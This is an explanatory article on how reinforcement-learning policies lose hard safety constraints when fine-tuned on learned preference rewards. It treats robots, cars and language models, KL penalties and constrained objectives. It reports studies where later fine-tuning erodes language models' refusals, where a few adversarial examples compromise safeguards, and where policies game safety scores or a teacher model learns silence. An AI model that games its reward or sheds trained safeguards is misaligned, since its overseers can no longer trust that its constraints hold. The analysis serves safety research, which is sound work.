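# Keeping hard safety constraints when a learned preference reward replaces an engineered one

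## The two training stages and what a hard constraint is

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and outputs an action, such as wheel speeds for a robot, steering for a car or the next word for a chatbot. A reward is a number that scores what the policy did, and training adjusts the policy to score higher. For an engineered reward, engineers write the scoring rule by hand, with points for reaching a goal and deductions for collisions, speeding or harmful answers. For a preference reward, they show people two behaviours at a time, ask which one they prefer, and fit a scoring model to the answers.

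Some developers train a policy on the engineered reward until it is competent and tolerably safe, then fine-tune it on the preference reward. The deduction for a collision is part of the engineered reward, so it no longer applies during fine-tuning. The policy may then stop being careful, because the preference reward does not necessarily require it to be. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveyed robots that keep learning after deployment and found that existing systems have no explicit rule against updates that make a robot lose safety-critical capabilities.

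The problem is most serious for a hard constraint, which must hold in every state or episode. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, observe that under a hard constraint a policy must never forget its safe behaviour. They used soft constraints, which need to hold only on average, in their own experiments to study the trade-off between safety and adaptation.

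### A robot, a car and a language model

In *EnQuery*, De Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024) trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal past one person and four obstacles. Their engineered reward gave 20 points for arriving and subtracted 1.2 for a collision, 20 for running out of time and 2 for driving in a loop. They then used a simulated rater that compared pairs of routes and always picked the one that stayed farther from the person. They fitted a preference reward to these choices and trained the robot further on a mixture of the two rewards, weighted 0.06 for the preference reward and 0.94 for the engineered one.

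The robot collided in 6% of runs before the second stage and in 3.4% to 3.9% after it, depending on how the researchers gathered the comparisons. Its closest approach to the person grew from 1.2 metres to between 2.1 and 3.2. It also ran out of time in 2.4% to 9.6% of runs, which it had not done before. The fall in collisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier figure comes from six crashes in 100 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 13%. The simulated rater also preferred more distance, which favours safety, and the engineered reward was never removed. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), a similar robot study that used real people's comparisons, the preference reward again had only a minority weight, 0.2.

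The switch to a learned reward is cleaner in the car case. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers pre-trained a lane-changing policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Participants then watched pairs of video clips and chose the one whose lane-changing style suited them better. The researchers fitted a reward to those choices and fine-tuned the policy on it, again with PPO. The participants were judging style, and an appealing style can still be dangerous. *DriveDPO* (2025) criticises TrajHF, another method that fine-tunes a driving model towards human style, for not explicitly considering safety. Driving methods often don't fit the two-stage pattern, however. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which the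 first stage is mostly imitation of recorded human drivers, with no engineered reward.

For a language model, the counterpart of a collision penalty is a score that marks down harmful answers. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained Mistral and Qwen models with a safety score on harmful prompts and a separate helpfulness reward on harmless ones. It then fine-tuned the models again, in one setting by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback, a collection of general preference data, and checked whether they still refused harmful requests. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) follows the two-stage order more closely, with safety training first and helpfulness training second, and measures both qualities along the way. The helpfulness stage reduced safety, but by much less than the safety stage had raised it.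 A safety score for text usually comes from a trained classifier, whereas a robot's collision penalty is a line of code, so the language-model studies test the sequence of stages better than they test the loss of a hand-written rule.

### Why engineers replace the hand-written reward

An engineered reward can only score what someone has written down. A typical one, from the driving-policy benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), gives 1 point for reaching the goal. It deducts points for colliding (more at higher speed), leaving the road, exceeding the speed limit, letting the time to collision get too short, and harsh acceleration or jerk. A simulator can compute all of these terms, but none of them measures whether a lane change looks natural or a yield is well timed, which are the examples Yang and colleagues give of what fixed rules miss.

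Policies can also score well on the written terms while driving badly. Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Comfort by Construction* that policies in driving simulators raise their safety scores with abrupt, last-second manoeuvres that passengers in a real car would not accept. Their engineered remedy limits the accelerations and jerks that the policy can command, and comfort violations stay below 1%. So part of what people mean by comfort can still be written as a formula.

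Robots that move among pedestrians are a harder case. A hand-written reward for them often relies on distance, but *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) argues that distance is only one of the aspects of a robot's movement that affect human comfort. *SPLC* (2026) makes the same point about social norms in crowds. Nobody has a formula for the helpfulness of an answer to an arbitrary question.

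Comparisons avoid this problem, since people can recognise a better yield or a better answer without defining it. But what the resulting reward contains depends on what was compared. *SPLC* includes collisions among the criteria for ranking two stretches of robot movement. De Heuvel and colleagues removed every route with a collision before the comparisons began, so their preference reward had no examples from which to learn that crashing is bad. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) used a racing game. To teach a fast style, the researchers labelled the shorter lap time as preferred in 1,429 pairs. To teach an aggressive style, they selected the policies that scored highest on measures such as the number of collisions. Although this was deliberate and in a game, it shows that a preference reward can reward the same conduct that an engineered reward would penalise.

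### From comparisons to a reward

The usual bridge from comparisons to a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. It gives each behaviour a score R and sets the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 unit for A gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. For a robot or a car, R is normally a sum over the steps of the episode, with a neural network scoring each step, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones as closely as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every behaviour changes nothing. (Engineers often rescale the scores afterwards, as de Heuvel and colleagues did, and a unit then no longer translates into these percentages.)

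This model represents hard constraints poorly for two reasons. No finite difference in scores yields a probability of exactly 100%, so the model cannot represent that a person would never accept a violation, whatever came with it. And because R is a sum, enough good steps can outweigh a bad one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes instead that people choose by regret, meaning how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available. This predicted human choices in a grid-world experiment better than the summed reward did. It improves the reward, but the result is still a reward to maximise, with no separate limit. Methods that skip the reward model and update the policy directly on the preferred and rejected examples also lack a separate limit.

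### Keeping the cost apart from the reward

Most reinforcement learning for driving puts safety into the reward as one more term, and Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, argue that this makes the balance between safety and everything else hard to set. The standard way to separate them is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost c, which scores unsafe events, and a budget d. The task is then to

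maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over the episodes that the policy produces. (Many versions also discount later steps.) The cost can be very plain. For a simulated running robot with a speed limit, Coursey and colleagues set it to 1 at every step where the speed exceeds 3.2096 metres per second and to 0 otherwise.

A cost separate from the reward is useful here because engineers can replace the reward and leave the cost unchanged. The protection this gives depends on the kind of limit they place on the cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, but distinguishing four strengths of claim is enough to examine what survives a change of reward.

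**A penalty in the reward** subtracts points for a behavior but doesn't limit how much of it can occur. In the driving reward above, a collision at speed 5 with a penalty weight of 0.5 subtracts 1 point, the same amount that reaching the goal adds. In the robot's reward, the penalty for running out of time was almost seventeen times the penalty for a crash.

The constraint in the formula above is a **limit on expected cost**. A common way to train under it is to multiply the cost by an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit.

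**A limit on the probability of violation** requires the chance that anything unsafe happens during an episode to stay below some δ.

**A condition in every state** allows no unsafe step at all, in any situation that the policy can reach.

To see how much these differ, suppose each episode has 500 steps and each step above the speed limit has a cost of 1. The engineers can either limit the average cost to 1 per episode or require that at most 2% of episodes contain any speeding.

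| Policy | When it speeds | Average cost | Episodes with speeding | Average cost ≤ 1 | Speeding in ≤ 2% of episodes | Never speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 step in every episode | 1 | 100% | met | broken | broken |
| B | 100 steps in 1 episode out of 100 | 1 | 1% | met | met | broken |
| C | all 500 steps in 1 episode out of 100 | 5 | 1% | broken | met | broken |
| D | never | 0 | 0% | met | met | met |

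Policy A stays within its average budget but speeds in every episode. Policy B has the same average cost, concentrated in a few bad runs, and the low average does not protect a person who is in the corridor during one of them. Policy C satisfies the limit on probability but exceeds the average budget, so at these settings meeting either limit does not guarantee meeting the other.

An episode with any violation has at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation can never exceed the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this inequality to replace a probability limit with a cost budget that is easier to train on. The budget is stricter than the limit it replaces. To guarantee the 2% rule this way, the engineers would need an average budget of 0.02 unsafe steps per episode, which would rule out policy B even though it already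 obeys the rule. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also stress that the two formulations are not equivalent. They developed a training method that accepts either one and tried it on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their guarantee holds with high probability, and only up to an error that comes from estimating the constraint on sampled episodes. They acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

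The every-state condition is even harder to meet through training. A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every possible sentence, including harmful ones, some probability. Fine-tuning can lower those probabilities but not to zero. This is one reason engineers add shields, which are components outside the policy that check each action at run time and block unsafe ones.

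### A delivery robot as running example

Suppose a delivery robot has a speed limit near people. After training on its engineered reward, it breaks the limit in 1 of 1,000 episodes. Its engineers then fine-tune it on a preference reward that scores a speeding episode 1 unit higher than a compliant one, perhaps because the raters noticed quick deliveries more than they noticed the people in the hallway. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 1-unit difference means that the raters would pick the speeding episode about 73 times in 100, which is a mild preference.

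To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each episode as a single choice between speeding and complying, with probability p of speeding. The first-stage policy, which comes from the engineered training, has p = 0.001. A speeding episode has a cost of 1 and a compliant one has a cost of 0, so the average cost and the probability of violation both equal p, and the difference between policies A and B in the table disappears. Real episodes contain hundreds of decisions, and the robot meets people in only some of them, so the example can illustrate a mechanism but cannot predict a violation rate.

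If the engineers set the limit at 1 violation in 1,000 episodes, the first-stage policy exactly meets it, but fails the every-state condition before fine-tuning starts. If a compliant episode scores 0 and a speeding one scores 1, the average preference reward equals the violation rate, p. Any gain in preference reward is then an equal rise in violations, and the policy with the highest reward speeds in every episode. In practice, most engineers who optimise a preference reward add a penalty for moving away from the first-stage policy, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

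## How safety learned in the first stage is lost

A policy can only lose safety that it learned in the first stage, and it may have learned less than the engineers intended. A reward with a collision penalty can still favour reckless driving if the other rewards for driving outweigh the penalty. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised a test that converts a collision penalty into the highest crash rate at which the reward still favours driving.

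### What the first stage established

The test compares three trips. In one, the car reaches its destination. In another, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the last, it stays parked. Let G stand for the total reward of a trip. If a car that sets out arrives with probability p and crashes otherwise, driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes).

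Rearranging gives the crash probability at this point of indifference:

1 − p = (G(arrives) − G(parked)) / (G(arrives) − G(crashes)).

A car that crashes less often than this earns more by driving, and a car that crashes more often earns more by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues applied the formula to a 2018 reward for crossing intersections. It gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. If a crossing takes 4 seconds, arriving is worth 0.8, crashing halfway is worth −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit is worth −1. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same expected value when the probability of a crash is 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%. Under this reward, crossing scores better than waiting even for a car that crashes on almost one attempt in six, or once every 110 metres. Lowering the threshold to 1 crash in 1,000 crossings,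 the same rate as the delivery robot's speeding limit, would require a collision penalty of about 1,800 instead of 10.

Other published rewards did no better. Knox and colleagues examined ten in detail and could do the calculation for nine. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash than to staying parked. The other two were the intersection reward and one that tolerated about one collision per kilometre. By the researchers' rough estimate, even drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than the stricter of these two allows. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply, and the calculations rest on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but reasonable changes to those assumptions would not come close to closing the gaps. The robot reward of de Heuvel and colleagues has a similar flaw. It penalises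 running out of time so much more than crashing that, on those two penalties alone, crashing scores higher than standing still.

A reward that barely penalises collisions can still produce a careful driver, because a crash usually ends the trip and the car loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. One reward for the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre and subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculated that, on a 1-kilometre route, a car would earn 1,003 points for arriving and 501 for crashing halfway. Almost all of the difference comes from the 500 metres the car did not drive. If engineers replace this reward with one that gives nothing for distance, they remove most of the deterrent to crashing, even if they keep the collision term.

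The weights may also fail to carry over to a second stage because trial and error fits them to a particular algorithm and length of training. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the trained policy drove satisfactorily. A large penalty can teach a policy that still drives badly never to move, which is one argument for small penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start from a good policy or raise the penalty as driving improves. A competent first-stage policy provides that starting point, so a strict penalty should be easier to introduce in the second stage than in the first.

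Knox and colleagues also suggest applying their checks to learned rewards. The delivery robot's preference reward fails the simplest check, which compares two episodes, because it scores the speeding episode above the compliant one.

### The new objective no longer rewards safety

A policy can lose its safety even when the reward neither encourages nor penalizes unsafe behavior. If speeding and compliant episodes receive the same reward, nothing in the reward corrects an update that happens to make speeding more likely.

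Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured such losses in language models with 1 billion parameters. They first used example answers to train the models to refuse harmful requests. They then trained the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model, on 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. The refusal rate fell by an average of 32 percentage points across three sets of harmful requests, with drops ranging from 12 to 52 points.

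In another run, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of DPO to train the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Accuracy rose from near zero to 59%, but refusals fell by 17 points despite a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Since correct arithmetic doesn't conflict with refusing harmful requests, the loss was a side effect. The first stage in these experiments used example answers instead of an engineered reward, and the arithmetic run had no preference reward. But the experiments do measure safety before and after a second stage that doesn't train for it.

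In the same study, models that looked equally safe after the first stage still differed in how much safety they lost. Only the last 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of their pretraining varied. One model ended on ordinary web text, and another on descriptions of harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. Before the second stage, the critique-trained model refused no more often than the web-text model. It then lost 24 points under DPO, compared with 32 for the web-text model, and 6 points in the arithmetic run, compared with 17. The advantage shrank to about half a point when the same amount of text came at the end of a much longer pretraining run. The critique-trained model also refused more harmless requests.

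How much a model loses also depends on the preference data. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on one objective and then on another, in both orders and on four datasets. They counted how often training had widened the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected answer. A score of 50% is the neutral baseline. Two of the datasets covered harmlessness and helpfulness:

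| Dataset | Harmlessness after helpfulness training only | After harmlessness training only | After harmlessness, then helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 41.1% | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73.5% | 95.6% | 95.9% |

On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training alone made the model less harmless than it was at the start. When it followed harmlessness training, it erased about a third of the gain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training alone made the model more harmless, and as a second stage it did no damage on average. Two datasets can't establish a rule, and the harmlessness signal in PKU-SafeRLHF was also much stronger, which may explain part of the difference. But engineers could run the same check before committing to a second stage, by training a separate copy of the model on the preference data alone and measuring whether it becomes more or less safe.

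On the other datasets, training on coherence partly undid a learned preference about verbosity, while instruction-following and honesty each improved when the other came second. An average can also hide losses on individual examples, which matter for a hard constraint. In the PKU-SafeRLHF run that ended with helpfulness, the model's preference for the harmless answer did not grow on 28% of the harmlessness pairs, although the overall score barely moved. However, both stages were preference training, and the percentages are not violation rates because the researchers scored fixed answers instead of letting the model write its own.

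### Preference data contain few rare failures

Raters can only mark down a failure if they see it, and a competent first-stage policy rarely fails. The delivery robot speeds in 1 of 1,000 episodes. Raters who compare 500 pairs of its episodes watch 1,000 episodes, and there is a 37% chance that none includes speeding. To see about 100 speeding episodes, they would need to compare 50,000 pairs, or 500,000 if the robot sped a tenth as often after the first stage.

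Without such examples, the preference reward has to extrapolate. Suppose raters see only compliant episodes and tend to prefer the quicker deliveries. The fitted reward may then give higher scores to shorter delivery times, including those the robot can achieve only by speeding, even if every rater would object to speeding. One or two examples would hardly help, because a single pair among 500 is only 0.2% of the preference data.

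Engineers can deliberately add failures to the comparisons, for instance by simulating speeding episodes, but this works only for failures that someone has thought of. Developers of language models have an easier task because they can write harmful requests in bulk.

The evidence that lost exposure to earlier data causes this loss of safety comes more from arithmetic than from experiments. Bhandari and colleagues name it as one possible reason for the forgetting they saw, but they did not test it separately.

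### The policy reaches states the first stage never covered

A policy learns from the situations it encounters in training, and a new reward can change those situations. If raters prefer the delivery robot to take a shortcut through a loading bay, the robot will start to encounter forklifts and blind corners. The first stage may never have penalised it for speeding in the loading bay, because it never went there. A policy can also end up in unfamiliar states when the robot's body or surroundings change.

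Coursey and colleagues kept a safety rule fixed while they changed a robot's body or task. In one benchmark, the running robot with the speed limit loses its front or back leg and later gets it back, over eight phases of 1 million steps. In another, a four-legged robot loses two legs at a time under a limit of 2.6222 metres per second. In the third, Safe Continual World, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with 2 million steps per task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. Only this benchmark changes the reward along with the task, so it is the closest of the three to a switch of rewards, although the study used no preference reward.

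Several of the methods use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It adds this penalty to the training loss:

Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight in the network, θᵢ* is its value at the end of an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how much the policy depended on θᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers proposed two methods. Safe EWC uses this penalty and also subtracts 5 times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged and gives less protection to weights associated with high-cost behaviour. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) has no protection against forgetting but limits expected cost at each update.

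The table shows the cost accumulated in training, averaged over visits to a task, with standard deviations across five random seeds and all tasks.

| Method | Cost, running robot | Cost, four-legged robot | Cost, robot arm | Arm success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignores cost | 7,368 ± 2,759 | 9,181 ± 3,031 | 112,210 ± 245,724 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC, ignores cost | 6,423 ± 3,476 | 11,062 ± 2,273 | 130,253 ± 207,225 | 88% |
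| Cost-Fisher EWC | 6,294 ± 3,417 | 11,209 ± 1,457 | 126,259 ± 251,985 | 79% |
| CPO | 496 ± 110 | 886 ± 86 | 68,818 ± 92,071 | 85% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 831 ± 453 | 1,010 ± 369 | 55,758 ± 97,359 | 12% |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 577 ± 281 | 801 ± 83 | 18,057 ± 20,716 | 1% |
| Safe EWC | 393 ± 452 | 312 ± 66 | 25,014 ± 23,110 | 14% |

The PID version adjusts the Lagrange multiplier with a standard feedback controller. The researchers also tried replaying old experience during training. On the running robot, replay gave a cost of 667, but mainly because the robot learned to run so slowly that it seldom reached the limit. On the other two benchmarks, replay ran out of memory.

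Safe EWC is clearly better than CPO only for the four-legged robot. For the running robot, the two differ by about 100, which is small compared with a standard deviation of 452. For the arm, several of the standard deviations are larger than the averages. These standard deviations combine differences between tasks with differences between random seeds, so they don't show how much of the variation is chance, but they make the ranking of methods on the arm's cost unreliable.

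CPO's cost spiked when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgot the safety constraint when the reward changed. Unfamiliar movements around the mug could also have caused the spikes, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. In either case, violations rose while CPO's constraint was still in force. A policy fine-tuned on a preference reward with no cost term would not have even that constraint.

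Safe EWC avoided the spike at that switch, although the researchers say elsewhere that every method had more violations at the start of a task. It also completed only 14% of tasks, against 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom completes its task may also seldom reach past the mug, so some of the low cost could come from inactivity. The PID version had the lowest cost and a success rate of 1%, which also suggests this.

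The researchers also tested where to put the cost penalty. When they moved it from the reward to the training loss, the running robot's cost rose from 393 to 6,423 and its reward from 1,631 to 2,037. They suggest that the cost term was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss. But the new figures, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for PPO with EWC and no cost penalty, so the term probably had no effect. This could happen if the code added the recorded cost as a constant, because a term that doesn't depend on the weights doesn't affect how training changes them. Engineers who carry a cost penalty into preference fine-tuning could make the same mistake without seeing an error message.

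Cost-Fisher EWC produced about as much cost as PPO with EWC, but neither method ever penalised the policy for cost, so the policy had little safe behaviour to protect. The result therefore does not show that protecting old weights fails to protect safety. The methods that did respond to cost did so throughout training, so no run tested a policy that learns safety under a penalty and then continues training without that penalty.

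### Weight updates overwrite old behaviour

A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update that improves its behaviour in one can worsen it in another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. After training on episodes from elsewhere, the delivery robot could start speeding in a familiar hallway.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) come closer in *SafeAdapt* to the case missing from the study by Coursey and colleagues. They took policies that were safe in small grid worlds and adapted them to changed versions of those worlds. EWC did not reliably preserve safety in the original worlds. They explain that its penalty only encourages weights to stay close to their old values, so a strong enough reward can override it.

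Suppose moving one weight raises the reward at a steady rate g. The EWC penalty opposes this with a force of λF times the distance moved, so the weight settles at a distance of g/(λF). If the reward doubles in scale, the weight moves twice as far. A value of λ that protects the policy may be too weak if engineers scale up the preference reward.

Anisimov and colleagues replace this soft penalty with a fixed limit. They calculate a range for each weight within which the policy provably stays safe on the original task, and after each update they move any weight that has left its range back to the edge. The method needs a list of the unsafe actions in each state. The guarantee covers only the original task and only a policy that always takes its top-ranked action, so it would not cover new states or a language model that samples its words.

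*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) cites 2023 work by Qi and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning can substantially weaken a language model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on a few adversarial examples was enough to compromise a model's safety, and fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data could also degrade it unintentionally.

Later training can weaken safety without pushing directly against it. Bhandari and colleagues compared the direction of the second-stage updates with the direction that would have served the earlier objective. The cosine between them ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition and 0 means that the directions are perpendicular. This fits gradual drift better than direct conflict, but the evidence is weak. The model had 84 million adjustable weights, and with that many, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A small opposing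 push could also add up over many steps. *RefusalGuard* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to damage to the internal structures that produce refusals, a more specific cause than general forgetting. Its evidence comes from fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which is closer to an attack than to preference fine-tuning.

The form of the safe answers may also make them easy to overwrite. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that one Llama model began half of its answers to harmful requests with the same five words. They then trained a model to give a fixed refusal to harmful requests and, separately, to give a fixed, unrelated sentence. It learned each within about 100 steps. This suggests that a model can learn a stock refusal without learning much about why the request is harmful.

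One remedy is to train models on varied answers that explain what is wrong with each request, instead of on fixed refusals. Among models that had learned safety from example answers, those trained on varied answers gave harmful answers 16 to 19 percentage points less often after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. The remedy helped less in models that had learned safety through DPO. A Mistral model trained on standard preference pairs went from 0.06% harmful answers to 75% after the harmless fine-tuning. With the remedy, it reached 71%.

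## What a KL penalty does and does not bound

The usual defence against these losses is the KL penalty. During fine-tuning, the policy π then maximises

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the preference reward and π_ref is the first-stage policy, which serves as the reference. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the behaviours y that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient β is the price of one nat, so a small β allows a large change.

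### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from little more than the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. One way through the algebra starts from a guess, the first-stage policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

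π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the first-stage policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this for r in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero when π equals π* and lowers the objective otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. This argument holds only if Z is finite, which is always true when the reward has an upper limit. Dymetman traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

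Under the formula, a behaviour with a higher reward gains probability at the expense of one with a lower reward, even if the higher-reward behaviour is a speeding violation rather than a smoother turn. Real training only approaches this optimum, so the formula describes the policy that fine-tuning moves towards but gives little information about where training stops.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate KL term, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds the same anchor into the loss. The rearranged formula above expresses the reward through the two policies, so it can replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. The term β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels. Writing L(y) for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), this leaves

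P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β L(B) − β L(A))).

Training adjusts π until these probabilities match the raters' choices. If raters pick the delivery robot's speeding episode over the compliant one 73 times in 100, matching them requires β L(speeding) − β L(compliant) = 1. The odds of speeding then rise by a factor of exp(1/β), as under an explicit penalty.

This anchor depends on having enough comparisons to estimate the 73%. If the data contain only one comparison between speeding and complying, and the rater chose speeding, the loss keeps falling as speeding becomes more likely, whatever the value of β. Only the length of training and the other examples limit how far the policy shifts toward speeding.

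### The delivery robot under different penalties

The robot starts with odds of 1 to 999 of speeding, and its preference reward scores speeding 1 unit higher than complying. Applying the formula gives these results:

| β | Factor on the odds of speeding | Episodes with speeding | KL from the first-stage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.73% | 0.008 nats |
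| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 nats |

Every row exceeds the limit of 1 violation in 1,000 episodes. A looser limit of 2 in 1,000 would need a β of at least 1.44. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses a default β of 0.1, but a β from one project means little in another because the formula depends only on the ratio r/β. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

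A safer first stage helps, but a weaker penalty can cancel the benefit. If the robot began by speeding in 1 of 1,000,000 episodes, it would end up speeding in 2.2% of episodes with a β of 0.1. Halving β to 0.05 would raise that to 99.8%.

### What a budget in nats guarantees

Engineers can also cap the KL divergence itself, and a cap gives a guarantee that holds for any reward. Sort all episodes into two groups, speeding and compliant. Sorting discards detail, and discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence. So if the first-stage policy speeds with probability q and the new one with probability p,

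p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

With q = 0.001, a cap of 0.01 nats limits p to about 0.8%, a cap of 0.1 nats to about 3.7%, and a cap of 1 nat to about 22%. A cap of 6.9 nats allows the robot to speed in every episode. Guaranteeing that the rate at most doubles would require a cap of about 0.0004 nats, and the preference reward could then change almost nothing.

These are worst cases. With a reward unrelated to speeding, the policy might use the whole KL budget on smoother turns. But with the robot's preference reward, it uses the whole budget on speeding and reaches the 3.7% at a β of about 0.27.

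The cap has to cover the whole episode. An allowance of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 5 nats over 500 steps, which is enough to allow speeding in about 80% of episodes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, recommend thinking in terms of total KL for this reason. They trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. A fixed penalty per token did not work, because either the policy found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty kept it from learning at all. They then capped the KL for the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

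With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Switching to silence used much of the budget, but staying silent then added little KL. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the KL per token fell, but the teacher was silent at least as often. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated the untrained model above the 20-nat policy in 89% of comparisons. The experiment had no safety stage and no preference reward, so it is evidence about how far a policy can move on a given budget, not about lost safety.

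### Only impossible behaviour stays impossible

The formula multiplies the old probability of each behaviour by a factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The KL divergence is also infinite if the new policy does anything the old one could never do, so a finite KL rules out such behaviour, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Any other behaviour can become more likely, however rare it was. A KL of ten nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the first-stage policy showed it once in 22,026 episodes.

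Learned policies rarely give an action exactly zero probability. A policy that draws its speed from a bell curve always has some chance of exceeding the speed limit, unless the robot's motor controller makes that impossible.

The problem is worse when the first stage learned by imitation, as it usually does in driving. A model trained on careful drivers cannot rule out everything they would refuse to do, especially in situations the recordings do not cover, so it gives some of those actions a small probability. A policy can therefore stay close to the model without staying close to the drivers. Cohen and colleagues prove for an idealised imitator that, after an unprecedented event, a policy can reach nearly the highest possible reward with only a modest KL divergence from the imitator. The bound on this divergence depends on how simply the event and the goal can be described, and it rises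 only extremely slowly with more training data.

One proposed remedy is a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of several plausible models of the demonstrator. If one of those models matches the demonstrator, actions the demonstrator would never take get a probability of exactly zero. The policy asks for help when too little total probability remains. Nobody has a practical way to compute this policy for a large model.

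### What an average conceals

A cap on average KL does not control where behavior changes. Suppose 1 in 100 of the delivery robot's episodes happens in a crowded hallway, and fine-tuning makes the robot speed in all of those episodes but changes nothing else. The KL is 6.9 nats in each crowded episode, which averages out to 0.069 nats across all episodes. The robot speeds in 1.1% of episodes overall, well below the 3.7% that a cap of 0.1 nats allows, even though it always speeds in the crowded hallway.

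Language models have the same problem when developers average the KL over prompts that include few harmful requests. If the fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests, the penalty does not measure changes in how the model responds to them.

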